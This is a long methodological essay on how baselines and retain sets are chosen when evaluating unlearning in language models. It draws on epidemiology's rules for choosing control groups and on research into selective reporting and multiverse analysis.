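A model retrained without the forget set is a good standard when the forget set is a definite list of examples. If the unlearned model doesn't match it exactly, evaluators still have to choose which prompts to compare the two on. If the target is a capability, they also have to decide what counts as part of that capability before retraining, even though the retrained model was supposed to settle that.

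### Results that hold for every reasonable class

Some verdicts don't seem to depend on the class. A model that produces only gibberish has lost its abilities on any retain set. One model can also do better than another on every test. RA² scored at least as high as RMU on all four of Ling and colleagues' tests, so any weighted average of the four favours RA². (It had forgotten slightly less, so this isn't a complete victory.)

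But no removal is selective relative to every class. If the baseline is the forget set itself, the two losses are identical and $S(B)$ is zero. Paraphrases of the forget set would give a value near zero if the method worked well. Someone who claims that a result holds for every *reasonable* class has to exclude these baselines and decide whether ordinary virology is a reasonable baseline for hazardous virology. "Reasonable" then plays the same role as "appropriate" in the dispute between Boorse and Kingma. The claim can still be true and useful, but it is about a family of classes, so readers need to know which classes the family includes.

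### Relative claims can be false

Although selective removal is relative to a class, claims about it can still be true or false. Kingma grants that Boorse's theory gives accurate and value-free answers once someone has fixed the reference classes. By analogy, once a researcher has named the model, the target, the baseline and the measure, the size of the loss is a matter of fact. For example, the claim that Peleg and colleagues' RMU model kept the facts closest to the *Challenger* disaster is false.

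People can also criticize the choice of class. An average over football and biology questions is a poor basis for a claim about biology because, as Reichenbach argued, a narrower class with enough data gives better predictions. Salmon's idea of homogeneity suggests dividing a retain set wherever the losses differ, for example by subject, question form or whether the prompt mentions a pathogen.

Repeating such divisions can't produce a uniquely correct class. A model that always gives its most likely answer either still gets a question right after unlearning or doesn't, so the only fully homogeneous classes are the ones Coffa's objection allowed, in which the model has lost every answer or none. These classes merely restate the results. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) also points out that finite data can't verify a requirement about every possible division. It argues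 that statistical tools can reduce the problem when a system makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case.

One team could therefore report that a model lost hazardous biology selectively relative to MMLU, while another reports that the same model's loss was not selective relative to college biology, and both could be right. If the teams still disagreed about whether to release the model, more test questions might not help, because they might be disagreeing about how much ordinary biology is worth giving up.

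## What epidemiology teaches about choosing controls

Epidemiologists also have to choose comparison groups, and the choice can determine whether a food or a drug appears to cause a disease. They have developed rules for making this choice, partly by studying cases where researchers chose badly.

### Cases, controls and the odds ratio

A case-control study compares people who have a disease, the cases, with people who don't, the controls. The researcher counts how many people in each group had some earlier exposure, such as smoking. The design suits rare diseases, because following healthy people until enough of them fall ill could take decades. Breslow, in *Case-Control Studies*, traces the design to an 1843 comparison of the occupations of men with consumption and men with other diseases. It became prominent in 1950, when three such studies linked smoking to lung cancer.

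The usual result is an odds ratio. If $a$ cases had the exposure and $b$ didn't, and the corresponding numbers of controls are $c$ and $d$, then

$$OR=\frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

Suppose 120 of 200 cases were exposed, so their odds of exposure are 120/80 = 1.5. The table compares these cases with three possible control groups of 200 people each.

| Controls exposed | Controls not exposed | Odds among controls | Odds ratio |
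|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 120 | 0.67 | 2.25 |
| 50 | 150 | 0.33 | 4.5 |
| 120 | 80 | 1.5 | 1 |

The cases are the same people in every row, but the exposure seems to more than double the odds of disease in the first row, more than quadruple them in the second, and make no difference in the third.

Jerome Cornfield showed in 1951 that the odds ratio is the same whether one compares the odds of exposure in sick and healthy people or the odds of disease in exposed and unexposed people. For a rare disease, it is also close to the ratio of the risks in exposed and unexposed people. But a study that compares cases with controls can estimate these ratios only if the controls have the same mix of exposed and unexposed people as the population that produced the cases.

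The frequency version of selective pruning's score has almost the same form as the odds ratio. The cases are Python tokens, the controls are tokens from the baseline dataset, and a token is "exposed" if the neuron being scored is active on it. For a neuron active on 120 of 200 Python tokens, the three control groups would give scores of 1.5, 2.4 and 1. These differ from the odds ratios because the score divides shares instead of odds, but both measures rank the control groups in the same order.

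### Three principles and a constraint

*Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies I. Principles* (Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1992) gives three principles for choosing controls, each meant to reduce a different bias.

The study base principle guards against selection bias. The study base is the population and period that produced the cases. Controls should represent it, but they need not represent the general population. One useful test is whether a control would have entered the study as a case if they had developed the disease. In a study of male infertility, for example, the cases are men who tried to have children and sought medical help. Men who would never see a doctor about infertility could not have become cases. If the control group includes them, anything associated with visiting doctors may seem to be associated with infertility.

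The deconfounding principle concerns other causes of the disease that are associated with the exposure. If coffee drinkers smoke more than other people, coffee can appear to cause a cancer that smoking causes. Researchers can adjust for smoking if they have measured it, so the choice of controls matters most for factors they haven't measured. Using the cases' siblings as controls, for instance, reduces genetic differences between the groups.

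The comparable accuracy principle is meant to prevent information bias, which comes from errors in measuring the exposure. The errors should be similar in cases and controls, which is hard to achieve in interviews because ill people may remember their habits differently from healthy people. Wacholder and colleagues admit that following this principle can make an estimate worse. In their example, the true odds ratio is 6. Misclassifying a fifth of the people in both groups lowers it to 2.7, while misclassifying a fifth of the cases alone lowers it to 3.2, which is closer to the truth. The principle is still useful because unequal errors can create an association where none exists. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in each group were exposed, so the true odds ratio is 1. Misclassifying a fifth of the cases alone raises it to 1.18, while the same errors in both groups leave it at 1.

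An efficiency principle limits the other three, since researchers have to learn as much as they can with the time and money available. More controls improve precision, with diminishing returns. According to Breslow, a study with $M$ controls per case has $M/(M+1)$ of the statistical efficiency it would have with unlimited controls, or 50% with one control per case and 80% with four. Adding controls does not correct for drawing them from the wrong population.

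In 1992 researchers often found controls in hospitals or by dialling random telephone numbers. *Modern sources of controls in case-control studies* (2025) extends the principles to electronic health records, insurance claims, public online data and social media. These sources are far larger but can still exclude whole groups, as a database of insurance claims excludes uninsured people. Web text is a similarly convenient source of retain data, and it is often just as unclear what it represents.

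### Coffee and pancreatic cancer

*Coffee and Cancer of the Pancreas* (MacMahon, Yen and colleagues, 1981) is a famous example of how much can depend on the controls. The researchers questioned 369 patients with pancreatic cancer and 644 controls about their habits. After adjustment for smoking, people who drank up to two cups of coffee a day had 1.8 times the risk of those who drank none (95% confidence limits 1.0 and 3.0), and people who drank three or more cups had 2.7 times the risk (1.6 and 4.7). The team estimated that coffee might account for as much as half of all pancreatic cancer, according to *Coffee and Pancreatic Cancer*, an interview with MacMahon that The Epi Monitor published that spring.

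The controls were other patients of the doctors who were treating the cases. This choice probably left fewer coffee drinkers in the control group, although it seems to respect the study base, since patients of the same doctor would probably end up in the same hospital. Martin explains in *Example* that most of the doctors were gastroenterologists. Many of their other patients had digestive complaints, and the doctors had probably advised them to stop drinking coffee. The team also excluded controls with diseases related to smoking or alcohol, which removed still more coffee drinkers because smokers and drinkers tend to drink more coffee.

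In *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies II. Types of Controls*, Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues (1992) make the same criticism. They add that coffee may have caused some of the controls' complaints, which would have biased the result in the opposite direction. The size of the bias depends on how many controls had such conditions and how those conditions relate to coffee.

It would not have taken many. Martin gives the counts for part of the sample, in which 207 of 216 cases and 275 of 307 controls drank coffee:

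$$OR=\frac{207/9}{275/32}\approx 2.7$$

Suppose 19 of the 32 controls who drank no coffee had given it up because of their illness. Counting them as coffee drinkers would lower the odds ratio to about 1.0, so this 6% of the control group could account for the whole association.

MacMahon defended the controls in the interview. He said the questions had been about coffee drinking before the illness began, and that patients with digestive disorders might even be the better comparison, because pancreatic cancer also starts with digestive symptoms. He also pointed out that the association remained when the team left those patients out, although it became weaker. This suggests that the digestive patients had inflated the result but did not account for all of it.

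Later studies used different comparisons. Martin describes a 1985 study by Gold and colleagues that found its controls by random dialling. Its counts give an odds ratio of about 1.4, but with only 94 cases and 96 controls, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 3.4, so this study alone can't rule out the original 2.7. MacMahon's own team then collected new data, reported in *Coffee and pancreatic cancer (chapter 2)* (Hsieh, MacMahon and colleagues, 1986). They found only a slight increase in risk among the heaviest coffee drinkers and concluded that the data did not support the earlier reports. *Coffee Consumption and Digestive Tract Cancers* (La Vecchia, Ferraroni and colleagues, 1989) compared 214 pancreatic cancer patients with 1,944 hospital patients who had acute conditions outside the digestive tract, and found no consistent association.

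Cohort studies provide stronger evidence. They ask healthy people about coffee and wait to see who falls ill, so researchers don't have to pick controls afterwards and illness can't distort people's memories. *Coffee and pancreatic cancer risk among never‐smokers* (Zhou, Kuan and colleagues, 2018) followed 309,797 British women who had never smoked, 962 of whom developed pancreatic cancer. *Environmental Risk Factors of Pancreatic Cancer* gives the study's relative risk for five or more cups a day as 0.87, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.18. *Coffee Consumption and Pancreatic Cancer Risk* (Ran, Wang and Sun, 2016) pooled 20 cohort studies and found a 25% lower risk among the heaviest coffee drinkers than among the lightest.

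So coffee probably doesn't raise the risk. The choice of controls is a likely cause of the 1981 association, but Zhou and colleagues also mention leftover effects of smoking and faulty recall as possible explanations for such findings.

### Retain sets from the wrong population

If exposed and unexposed cases are equally likely to enter a study, a simple formula gives the effect of choosing controls unevenly. Let $f_1$ be the share of exposed healthy people who become controls and $f_0$ the share of unexposed healthy people who do. Then

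$$OR_{observed}=OR_{true}\times\frac{f_0}{f_1}$$

Hospital controls often cause this problem. Diabetics are more likely than other people to enter hospital with heart disease, so a control group of heart patients contains too many diabetics and, probably, too many people on a diabetic diet. This is Berkson's bias, in which exposure affects who is in hospital and so who can be chosen as a control. In the first row of the earlier table, the odds of exposure among the controls were 80 to 120. If exposed people are twice as likely to be in hospital, the odds become 160 to 120, and the odds ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.125. (Breslow writes that such sampling doubles the odds ratio, but his formula halves it.) The coffee study, by contrast, had too few exposed controls, which made its odds ratio too high.

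Wacholder and colleagues advise leaving out controls whose illness has any link to the exposure. They also recommend mixing several illnesses to limit the harm from one bad choice.

Filtering can bias a retain set, just as recruiting from hospital patients can bias a control group. Suppose a developer wants a baseline of harmless biology and removes every document that names a pathogen. A neuron that responds to viruses of all kinds is active on 30% of forget tokens and 10% of ordinary biology tokens, but on only 2% of the tokens that pass the filter. The filter raises its score from 3 (30/10) to 15 (30/2), so the neuron appears specific to dangerous material. Filtering GitHub text out of the Pile carries the same risk when the target is Python alone.

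To detect this, the developer could check which of the discarded documents are harmless and score the neurons on those too. A more general check is to compare the retain set with the population that matters. If that population is the requests of a company's customers, the developer can repeat the scoring or the test on a random sample of them. A large change in the results would mean that the retain set represented those requests poorly.

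### Sentence format as a confounder

Format can confound a comparison between datasets, just as smoking confounds a comparison between coffee drinkers and other people. Suppose a neuron is active on 80% of tokens in scientific papers and 20% of tokens in short questions and answers, whatever the subject. If papers make up nine tenths of the forget set and one tenth of the retain set, the neuron is active on 74% of forget tokens and 26% of retain tokens. Its score is 2.8, although it is unrelated to the target.

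Comparing papers only with papers and questions only with questions reveals the mistake, since the score is 1 in each case. Epidemiologists call this stratification. The alternative is to match the datasets from the start, as *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* does with its questions and answers. Chang and Lee found that performance suffers most on questions similar in form, which suggests that format is also worth controlling in tests of side effects.

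Matching controls only for differences someone has thought of. Two sets of questions can have the same form and still differ in length, vocabulary or the age of their sources.

### Tests of unequal difficulty

The comparable accuracy principle applies to tests of forgetting and retention. Suppose unlearning does equal damage everywhere, reducing the share of questions the model can answer without guessing from 80% to 40% on both the target and the baseline. The forget test requires written answers, so accuracy falls from 80% to 40%. The retain test offers four options, and the model guesses on the remaining questions, so accuracy falls from 85% to 55%. Measured selectivity is therefore 10 points (40 minus 30), although the true figure is zero.

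| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of either subject | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| Forget test, written answers | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| Retain test, four options | 85% | 55% | 30 |

Difficulty can have the same effect when the formats match. If the retain questions are so easy that a damaged model still answers them correctly, the damage will seem confined to the target.

One check is to give both tests to a model with indiscriminate damage, such as the original model with random noise added to its weights. If selectivity is well above zero for that model, the tests are probably not equally sensitive. The noise might by chance damage one subject more than another, so the check is worth repeating with several random seeds. Swapping the formats, so that the forget test has four options and the retain test asks for written answers, would separate the effect of format from the effect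 of subject.

### When the retain set is too close

Controls can also be too similar to the cases. Matching means choosing controls that resemble the cases in some respect, such as age. It becomes overmatching when it hides or blurs the effect under study. Wacholder and colleagues mention a study of head injuries and seizures that used the patients' friends as controls. If boxers and motorcycle racers tend to have friends who box and race, cases and controls will have similar numbers of head injuries whether or not injuries cause seizures. An extreme version would produce the third row of the earlier table, where 120 of the 200 controls are exposed and the odds ratio is 1.

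Breslow distinguishes several kinds of overmatching by their consequences. Matching on a factor that is related to the exposure but doesn't affect the disease wastes information and biases any analysis that ignores the matching. In one invented example, exposure multiplies the disease rate by five in both sexes, but far more men than women are exposed. Choosing controls with the same proportion of men as the cases lowers the overall odds ratio to 2, although separate analyses of men and women still give 5. Matching on a step between cause and effect is worse, because no analysis can then recover the effect. For example, researchers studying whether a blood pressure drug prevents heart attacks would remove the difference the drug makes if they matched cases and controls on blood pressure during treatment.

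In unlearning, ordinary virology might be too close a baseline for hazardous virology. A neuron that responds to viral replication would be about equally active on both and get a score near 1, so selective pruning would not remove it. Testing can have a similar problem. If the retain questions require the target knowledge, successful unlearning will lower accuracy on both the forget and retain questions, and selectivity will be near zero.

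Whether this is a mistake depends on what the researcher wants to find. A score near 1 correctly indicates that the neuron also matters for ordinary virology. It is misleading only if the researcher is looking for everything that hazardous virology depends on.

Repeating the comparison with increasingly distant baselines, such as virology, other biology, chemistry and then history, would show where the effect appears. Researchers could also check whether the method can detect anything with a close baseline. They could teach the model invented facts about the discovery of a fictitious virus, as Maini and colleagues did with fictitious authors. They would then look for neurons specific to those facts, using ordinary virology as the baseline. If deleting the highest-scoring neurons doesn't remove the invented facts, the method's failure to find neurons for the real target means little.

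### Controls that include cases

Some designs deliberately allow cases among the controls. In a case-cohort study, the researcher draws controls at random from the whole starting population, including people who later fall ill. This changes what the study estimates. Suppose 400 of 1,000 exposed people fall ill, compared with 200 of 1,000 unexposed people.

| Controls drawn from | Exposed : unexposed | Calculation | Result |
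|---|---|---|---|
| People who stayed healthy | 600 : 800 | (400/200) / (600/800) | 2.67, the odds ratio |
| Everyone | 1,000 : 1,000 | (400/200) / (1,000/1,000) | 2, the risk ratio |

Both answers are correct. The risk ratio is often more useful, for instance in measuring how well a vaccine works, and it doesn't require the disease to be rare. But it would be a mistake to report 2.67 as a risk ratio.

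Foster and colleagues' baseline includes the forget data, so it resembles the comparison group in a case-cohort study. This choice is legitimate, and reporting the forget set's share of the baseline would let readers convert its scores into scores against a clean retain set.

### What counts as a case

A study also needs a definition of its cases. Breslow advises researchers interested in hormones to study only cancer of the womb lining, and those interested in viruses to study only squamous cell cancer of the cervix. Grouping the types together as "uterine cancer" would dilute both effects.

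An unlearning study can define a case in two ways, once through the forget set used for training and again through the test of forgetting. In an appendix to the SHRED paper, Hu and colleagues checked how well the two definitions agree for WMDP. They searched the forget corpus for the words of seven or more letters in each correct answer, leaving out common words. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the 1,273 biology questions but only 46.1% of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions.

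Even when a question matches text in the forget corpus, the corpus may not teach the answer. Hu and colleagues examined five cybersecurity questions with matches and judged only one match to be genuine. In that case, the corpus taught a command very similar to the one in the answer. In another, the matching word was "address", but the question was about a return address in a computer's memory and the forget text was about the addresses of network devices. They estimate that the corpus teaches the knowledge behind roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions.

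That estimate is very uncertain. One fifth of 46.1% is about 9%, slightly below their range, and a sample of five is consistent with anything from almost none to about a third of the benchmark. The word search can also miss overlap, since a text may contain the same fact in shorter or different words. Hu and colleagues also had a reason to look for a mismatch, because SHRED lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points. A mismatch could explain that small drop, but so could a weakness in the method.

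The mismatch still matters for interpreting larger falls in score. To answer one question, a model must work out the output of a C program that repeatedly scrambles some numbers and adds up a checksum. A model that could no longer follow any C program would get it wrong and appear to have forgotten something about cybersecurity. Hu and colleagues suggest that RMU achieves its larger reductions by disrupting reasoning across the whole domain, including knowledge that was not in the corpus. A developer who wants to suppress hacking skills in general may welcome that, but it is poor evidence that the model lost what was in the forget set.

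Experts could sort the test questions by whether the forget corpus teaches the answer. If accuracy fell equally on both groups, the method would have suppressed the domain, or some general ability, instead of the particular texts.

### More than one control group

Early researchers often used several control groups. If patients with a dozen other diseases all drink less coffee than patients with pancreatic cancer, that is more convincing than a comparison with one other disease. MacMahon planned to add a second group, from the general population, to the next coffee study.

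Wacholder and colleagues are sceptical of using two control groups. If the groups give different answers, researchers have to decide which one is right and discard the other, so they might as well choose the better group at the start. Breslow replies that there may be no best group, or no agreement about which it is, and that different answers are a useful warning. Two groups with the same flaw will give the same wrong answer, and Breslow also cites Paul Rosenbaum's 1987 conclusion that an extra control group helps only if there is further information about whether it addresses a specific bias.

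Researchers studying tonsil removal and Hodgkin's disease used two control groups: the patients' siblings, to control for social class in childhood, and the patients' spouses, to control for social class in adulthood. The risk from tonsil removal seemed higher in the comparison with spouses, which suggested that social class at one of these ages was distorting one of the results.

An unlearning study could apply Rosenbaum's advice by using two baselines. Suppose the goal is to unlearn Python, the forget set comes from GitHub, and the researcher suspects that some high-scoring neurons respond to the licence notices at the top of GitHub files. One baseline would be Java and C files from GitHub, which also have these notices, and the other would be Java and C code from textbooks, which doesn't. The scores below are invented.

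| | Score against GitHub code | Score against textbook code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 7 | 8 | Responds to Python |
| Neuron 2 | 1.1 | 6 | Responds to something common on GitHub |

If the agreement held across fresh samples, the licence notices would be an unlikely explanation for neuron 1's score. But Java and C both use curly brackets where Python uses indentation, so neuron 1 might still be responding to any indented text, including poetry.

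### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the suspected cause can't have an effect, but the suspected bias can. Marc Lipsitch and colleagues recommended negative controls to epidemiologists in 2010, borrowing the idea from laboratory biology. In research on influenza vaccines, for example, vaccinated older people were less likely to die in winter than unvaccinated ones, but they were also less likely to die before the influenza season, when the vaccine had nothing to protect them from. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated, so at least some of the winter difference was not due to the vaccine.

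The same approach could test whether a fall on WMDP's biology questions is due to the biology in the forget set. The forget set consists of scientific papers, so a method might simply damage the model's handling of technical material. A researcher could run the method twice from the same original model:

1. Train one copy to forget the biology papers.
2. Train another copy to forget papers on geology, with the same retain set and settings. Stop when its loss on the geology papers has risen as much as the first copy's loss on the biology papers.
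3. Test both copies on the WMDP biology questions and on MMLU.

Suppose accuracy on the WMDP questions falls by 35 points in the first copy. If it falls by 2 points in the second, nearly all of the 35-point fall depends on the biological content. If it falls by 28 points, most of the 35-point fall would have happened with papers on an unrelated subject. The result would be harder to interpret if the geology papers contained a lot of biology, such as discussions of fossils, so the researcher should check for that before training.

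### Where the analogy fails

An epidemiologist who suspects that coffee causes cancer usually can't assign people to drink it for decades, but an unlearning researcher can delete a neuron and retest the model on the same questions. If everything else is held constant, the deletion must have caused any change in the answers. A badly chosen baseline may lead the researcher to rank the wrong neuron first, but deleting that neuron and testing the model on Java can reveal the mistake. The experiment can't reveal losses that nobody tests for, and as in selective pruning, another part of the network may take over the deleted neuron's function.

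Adding another comparison can also take far less work in unlearning than in epidemiology. MacMahon expected the new study with two control groups to take four years. Scoring neurons against another retain set requires only another run of the model over a sample of text, and testing a finished model on another benchmark takes similarly little effort. Wacholder and colleagues' advice to settle on one control group in advance is partly about saving effort, so it has much less force here. Comparing training retain sets takes more compute, because each one requires a new round of unlearning.

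Training retain sets also differ from control groups because they change what is being studied. MacMahon's choice of controls could not change who had cancer, but two teams that use different training retain sets end up with different models. If their results disagree, both teams may still have measured their own models correctly.

The biggest difference is that epidemiologists usually have a population to estimate. In the coffee study, it was everyone who would have been diagnosed at one of the participating hospitals if they had developed pancreatic cancer. Those people may be hard to identify exactly, but there is a right answer, so a control group can represent them well or badly. Unlearning has such a population when the target is a list of training examples, but not when it is a skill such as writing Python. The test for membership in the study base is whether someone would have become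 a case if they had developed the disease, and it doesn't apply to a Java file, which could not have become a Python file. For a skill, the researcher has to name a population, such as the requests that one company's customers will make next year, before anyone can say whether Wikipedia is a biased sample of it.

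## How unreported choices of baseline bias results

A researcher who hasn't specified a population in advance can choose one after seeing the results. If an unlearned model does badly on college biology and well on MMLU, MMLU may start to seem like the natural test of what the model kept. Psychologists have had the same problem in their experiments, and have worked out how much bias it can cause and some ways to limit it.

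### Degrees of freedom and forking paths

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) uses the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop collecting and which observations to leave out. Several options are often defensible. For example, roughly 30 psychology articles used cut-offs ranging from 1 to 5 seconds for "too slow" reactions.

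Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments in which no effect existed, so a test at the 5% level should have found one 5% of the time. The rate rose to 9.5% when the researcher could choose between two related outcome measures and their average, and to 60.7% when the researcher also had some freedom over sample size, control variables and experimental conditions. They also ran a real experiment with 20 students and used this freedom to "find" that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger.

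Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that this bias can arise without a deliberate search for a favorable result. A researcher may run only one test, but would have run a different one if the data had been different. Rubin (2017) summarizes their argument in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* as counting those alternative analyses as additional tests.

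Suppose a team tests an unlearned model on MMLU and finds that its virology score has dropped sharply. The team reasonably concludes that virology overlaps with the unlearning target, so it excludes that subject and reports the average of the rest. If the score had not dropped, the team would have kept it as evidence of precision. The team calculates only one average and never searches for a flattering one, but its decisions favour the method whatever the virology score is.

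### The choices in one unlearning study

The following menu is for a study that removes hazardous biology. The forget set, the model and the unlearning method all stay fixed.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | Wikipedia, biology abstracts, general web text | 3 |
| Filtering | None, or remove documents that name a pathogen | 2 |
| Sample size | 500 or 5,000 passages | 2 |
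| Mixture | Corpus alone, or half corpus and half questions with answers | 2 |
| Weight of the retain term | Low, medium, high | 3 |
| Stopping rule | Fixed number of steps, or a fixed forget score | 2 |
| Test retain set | MMLU, college biology, or neighbour questions | 3 |

These options give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 432 combinations. If the team can report one, two or all three tests instead of exactly one, there are seven ways to choose the tests and 1,008 combinations in total. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes how choices of prompt, model, sampling settings and metric multiply in the same way in a neighbouring field, and many of those choices have no principled default.

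Most of these combinations will give similar results, and nobody would try them all. But a reader who sees one result usually can't tell how many combinations the team tried.

### How much selection can add

Suppose a team measures one model's selectivity against $k$ baselines, and the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest score will on average be

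$$\mathbb{E}[\max]=\mu+m_k\,\sigma$$

where $m_k$ is about 1.16 for five baselines, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. If the true selectivity is 30 points and $\sigma$ is 3, a team that reports the best of ten will report 34.6 on average. Significance tests have the same problem. With ten independent tests at the 5% level and no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

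Scores computed against different baselines are rarely independent, though, because selectivity subtracts each baseline's fall from the same fall on the forget set. An unusual sample of forget questions therefore shifts all ten scores together. If the fall on the forget set and the fall on each baseline have independent errors with the same variance $v$, each selectivity has variance $2v$ and any two have covariance $v$, so their correlation is 0.5. The correlation is higher when baselines share questions or subjects.

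If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, because the researcher can exploit only the noise that differs between baselines. The table gives the results for ten baselines, with one-sided tests in the last column.

| Correlation | Expected inflation | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 σ | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.09 σ | 25% |
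| 0.9 | 0.49 σ | 12% |

Whether this matters depends on σ. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) repeated a comparison on TOFU with three random seeds and found a gain of 0.100 with a standard deviation of 0.003. Picking the best of ten such runs would add only about 0.005. But *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* found that, with gradient ascent on TOFU, scores from five seeds covered nearly the whole range of possible outcomes, so the best of the five would mostly reflect luck. Both examples vary the seed, but the same arithmetic applies to baselines.

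The formula also assumes that all the baselines have the same true mean, which is often false. The RMU model that Peleg and colleagues tested, for example, did far better on the narrow retain test than on the questions closest to the target, and most of that gap is surely real. Replication exposes a baseline that did well by luck, but a team that reported only the narrow test would get much the same figure again with fresh questions of the same kind, because that test is easier.

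### Tuning on a retain set and choosing between retain sets

Researchers can also bias a result by tuning on the retain set they later report. They try many settings and publish the best retain score. Some of the improvement is real, because different settings produce different models, but some of it is luck with those particular questions. By contrast, choosing between retain sets after testing doesn't change the model, only what it appears to have lost.

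Held-out questions solve the tuning problem, but they don't help with choosing between retain sets, because every random split of an easy retain set is easy. Listing all the retain sets tested helps with that choice but doesn't solve the tuning problem.

Papers differ in the data they use to choose settings. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses 15% of its evaluation data to choose settings and the other 85% for the final test. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) searches for settings using tinyMMLU, a small version of MMLU, then reports the average score of the three best settings on the full MMLU. *UnAct* (2026) has one rule that chooses settings using the same retain test data on which it reports results. The paper discloses this and recommends using held-out data in practice.

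Tuning on the forget set is easier to defend than tuning on the retain set. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared toolkit for testing unlearning methods, point out that the forget set in TOFU is the actual material to erase, so a developer may check it repeatedly until that material is gone. The retain set is only a sample of what the model should keep, so good performance on it is useful only if it extends to the rest.

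Some researchers openly choose the *training* retain set based on the results it produces, as Li and colleagues did with WikiText. This is a normal part of development, as long as the final test uses data that wasn't used to make the choice.

### Evidence from machine learning

No published study appears to have measured how often unlearning researchers leave out retain sets with unwelcome results. The evidence so far is indirect and shows that defensible choices can reverse conclusions about unlearning, and that selective reporting can distort results in other parts of machine learning.

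Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics by training 30 models with the facts in TOFU's forget set and 30 without them, then measuring how well each metric separated the two groups. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, TOFU's truth ratio scored 0.95 and word overlap with the right answer scored 0.79. They also checked whether each metric's results for unlearned models held up after the models were compressed or briefly retrained on the forget set. The truth ratio did poorly after retraining. The best metric overall was extraction strength, which measures how much of a text the model can complete word for word from its beginning.

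They then ranked eight unlearning methods by the harmonic mean of three scores: forgetting, utility and privacy. The privacy score measures how closely a model resembles a retrained one when an attacker tries to identify its training texts. An appendix ranks the same models without the privacy score. SimNPO in the table is a variant of NPO.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
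|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1st) | 0.49 (6th) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2nd) | 0.53 (5th) |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8th) | 0.87 (1st) |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Gradient difference goes from last to first, although no model has changed. The ranking without privacy is the worse of the two, because it places the retrained model below six of the eight methods, even though that model is the ideal they are trying to reach. (The appendix lists the retrained model's score as 0.58, but that figure includes privacy.) The retrained model's lead in the ranking with privacy proves little, since the privacy score favours it by construction. But rewarding a method for forgetting more than the ideal model is a clear fault in a ranking, and a reason to reject that ranking whatever result it gives.

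In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning in models that take both images and text. Five of the eight earlier benchmarks they reviewed test on the same data used for unlearning, and the other three separate the two only partly. Two of those three hold out forget examples but no retain examples. They also compared RMU with a method that adds a KL penalty on the retain set. RMU did clearly better at a learning rate of 0.00001, but the other method did better by a wide margin at 0.00005. Researchers who tested only one of these rates would have favored a different method depending on which rate they chose.

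Their own benchmark tests on held-out images, but these show the same people, landmarks, cars and fruits as the retain images used in training. One method raised a model's score on held-out fill-in-the-blank questions about retained images from 40.4% to 87.8%, presumably because the model learned the answers or the question format during unlearning. Since the ranking subtracts forget scores from retain scores, this gain counts in the method's favor. Holding out whole subjects, as Peleg and colleagues do with the tiers furthest from the target, is a stricter test.

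In the clearest study of dataset selection, *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), Roque, Soares and colleagues ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. With a suitable choice of four datasets, a typical number for this field, 46% of the methods could look like the best and 77% could reach the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) includes a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of every series. It beat the standard approach on all twenty datasets selected for presentation.

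*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents selective reporting in practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Some companies tested several models privately and published only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Researchers also often leave out information that would help readers judge a result. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audited papers that use a language model as the judge to compare systems, and found that about a fifth reported repeating the evaluation and under half reported any measure of uncertainty.

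Retain sets could be less vulnerable than these examples suggest, because many unlearning studies use the same few benchmarks. A team that left out MMLU would probably have to explain why. Neighbour sets leave more room for bias, because researchers often build their own. Researchers could audit a paper by comparing the test sets in its published code with those in its results, although they would miss any tests that the team deleted. Until someone does this, there is no basis for saying whether selective reporting is common or rare in unlearning research.

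### A multiverse for one claim

When many choices are defensible, researchers can try them all, as Steegen and colleagues proposed in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). They reanalyzed a study reporting that fertility during the menstrual cycle affected single women's religiosity differently from that of women in relationships. Reasonable ways of defining fertility, classifying relationships and excluding participants gave 120 versions of the data, only seven of which produced a significant result.

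The table below shows a small multiverse analysis of the claim that a method removes hazardous biology selectively. It varies the training retain set, the stopping rule and the format of the test questions. The two numbers on the right of each row give selectivity measured against ordinary biology and against history, with the target and baseline tested in the same format. All the numbers are invented.

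| Training retain set | Stopping rule | Question format | Fall on target | Selectivity, biology | Selectivity, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Fixed steps | Multiple choice | 32 | 20 | 30 |
| Wikipedia | Fixed steps | Written | 44 | 14 | 39 |
| Wikipedia | Fixed forget score | Multiple choice | 35 | 19 | 32 |
| Wikipedia | Fixed forget score | Written | 48 | 9 | 41 |
| Biology text | Fixed steps | Multiple choice | 18 | 15 | 14 |
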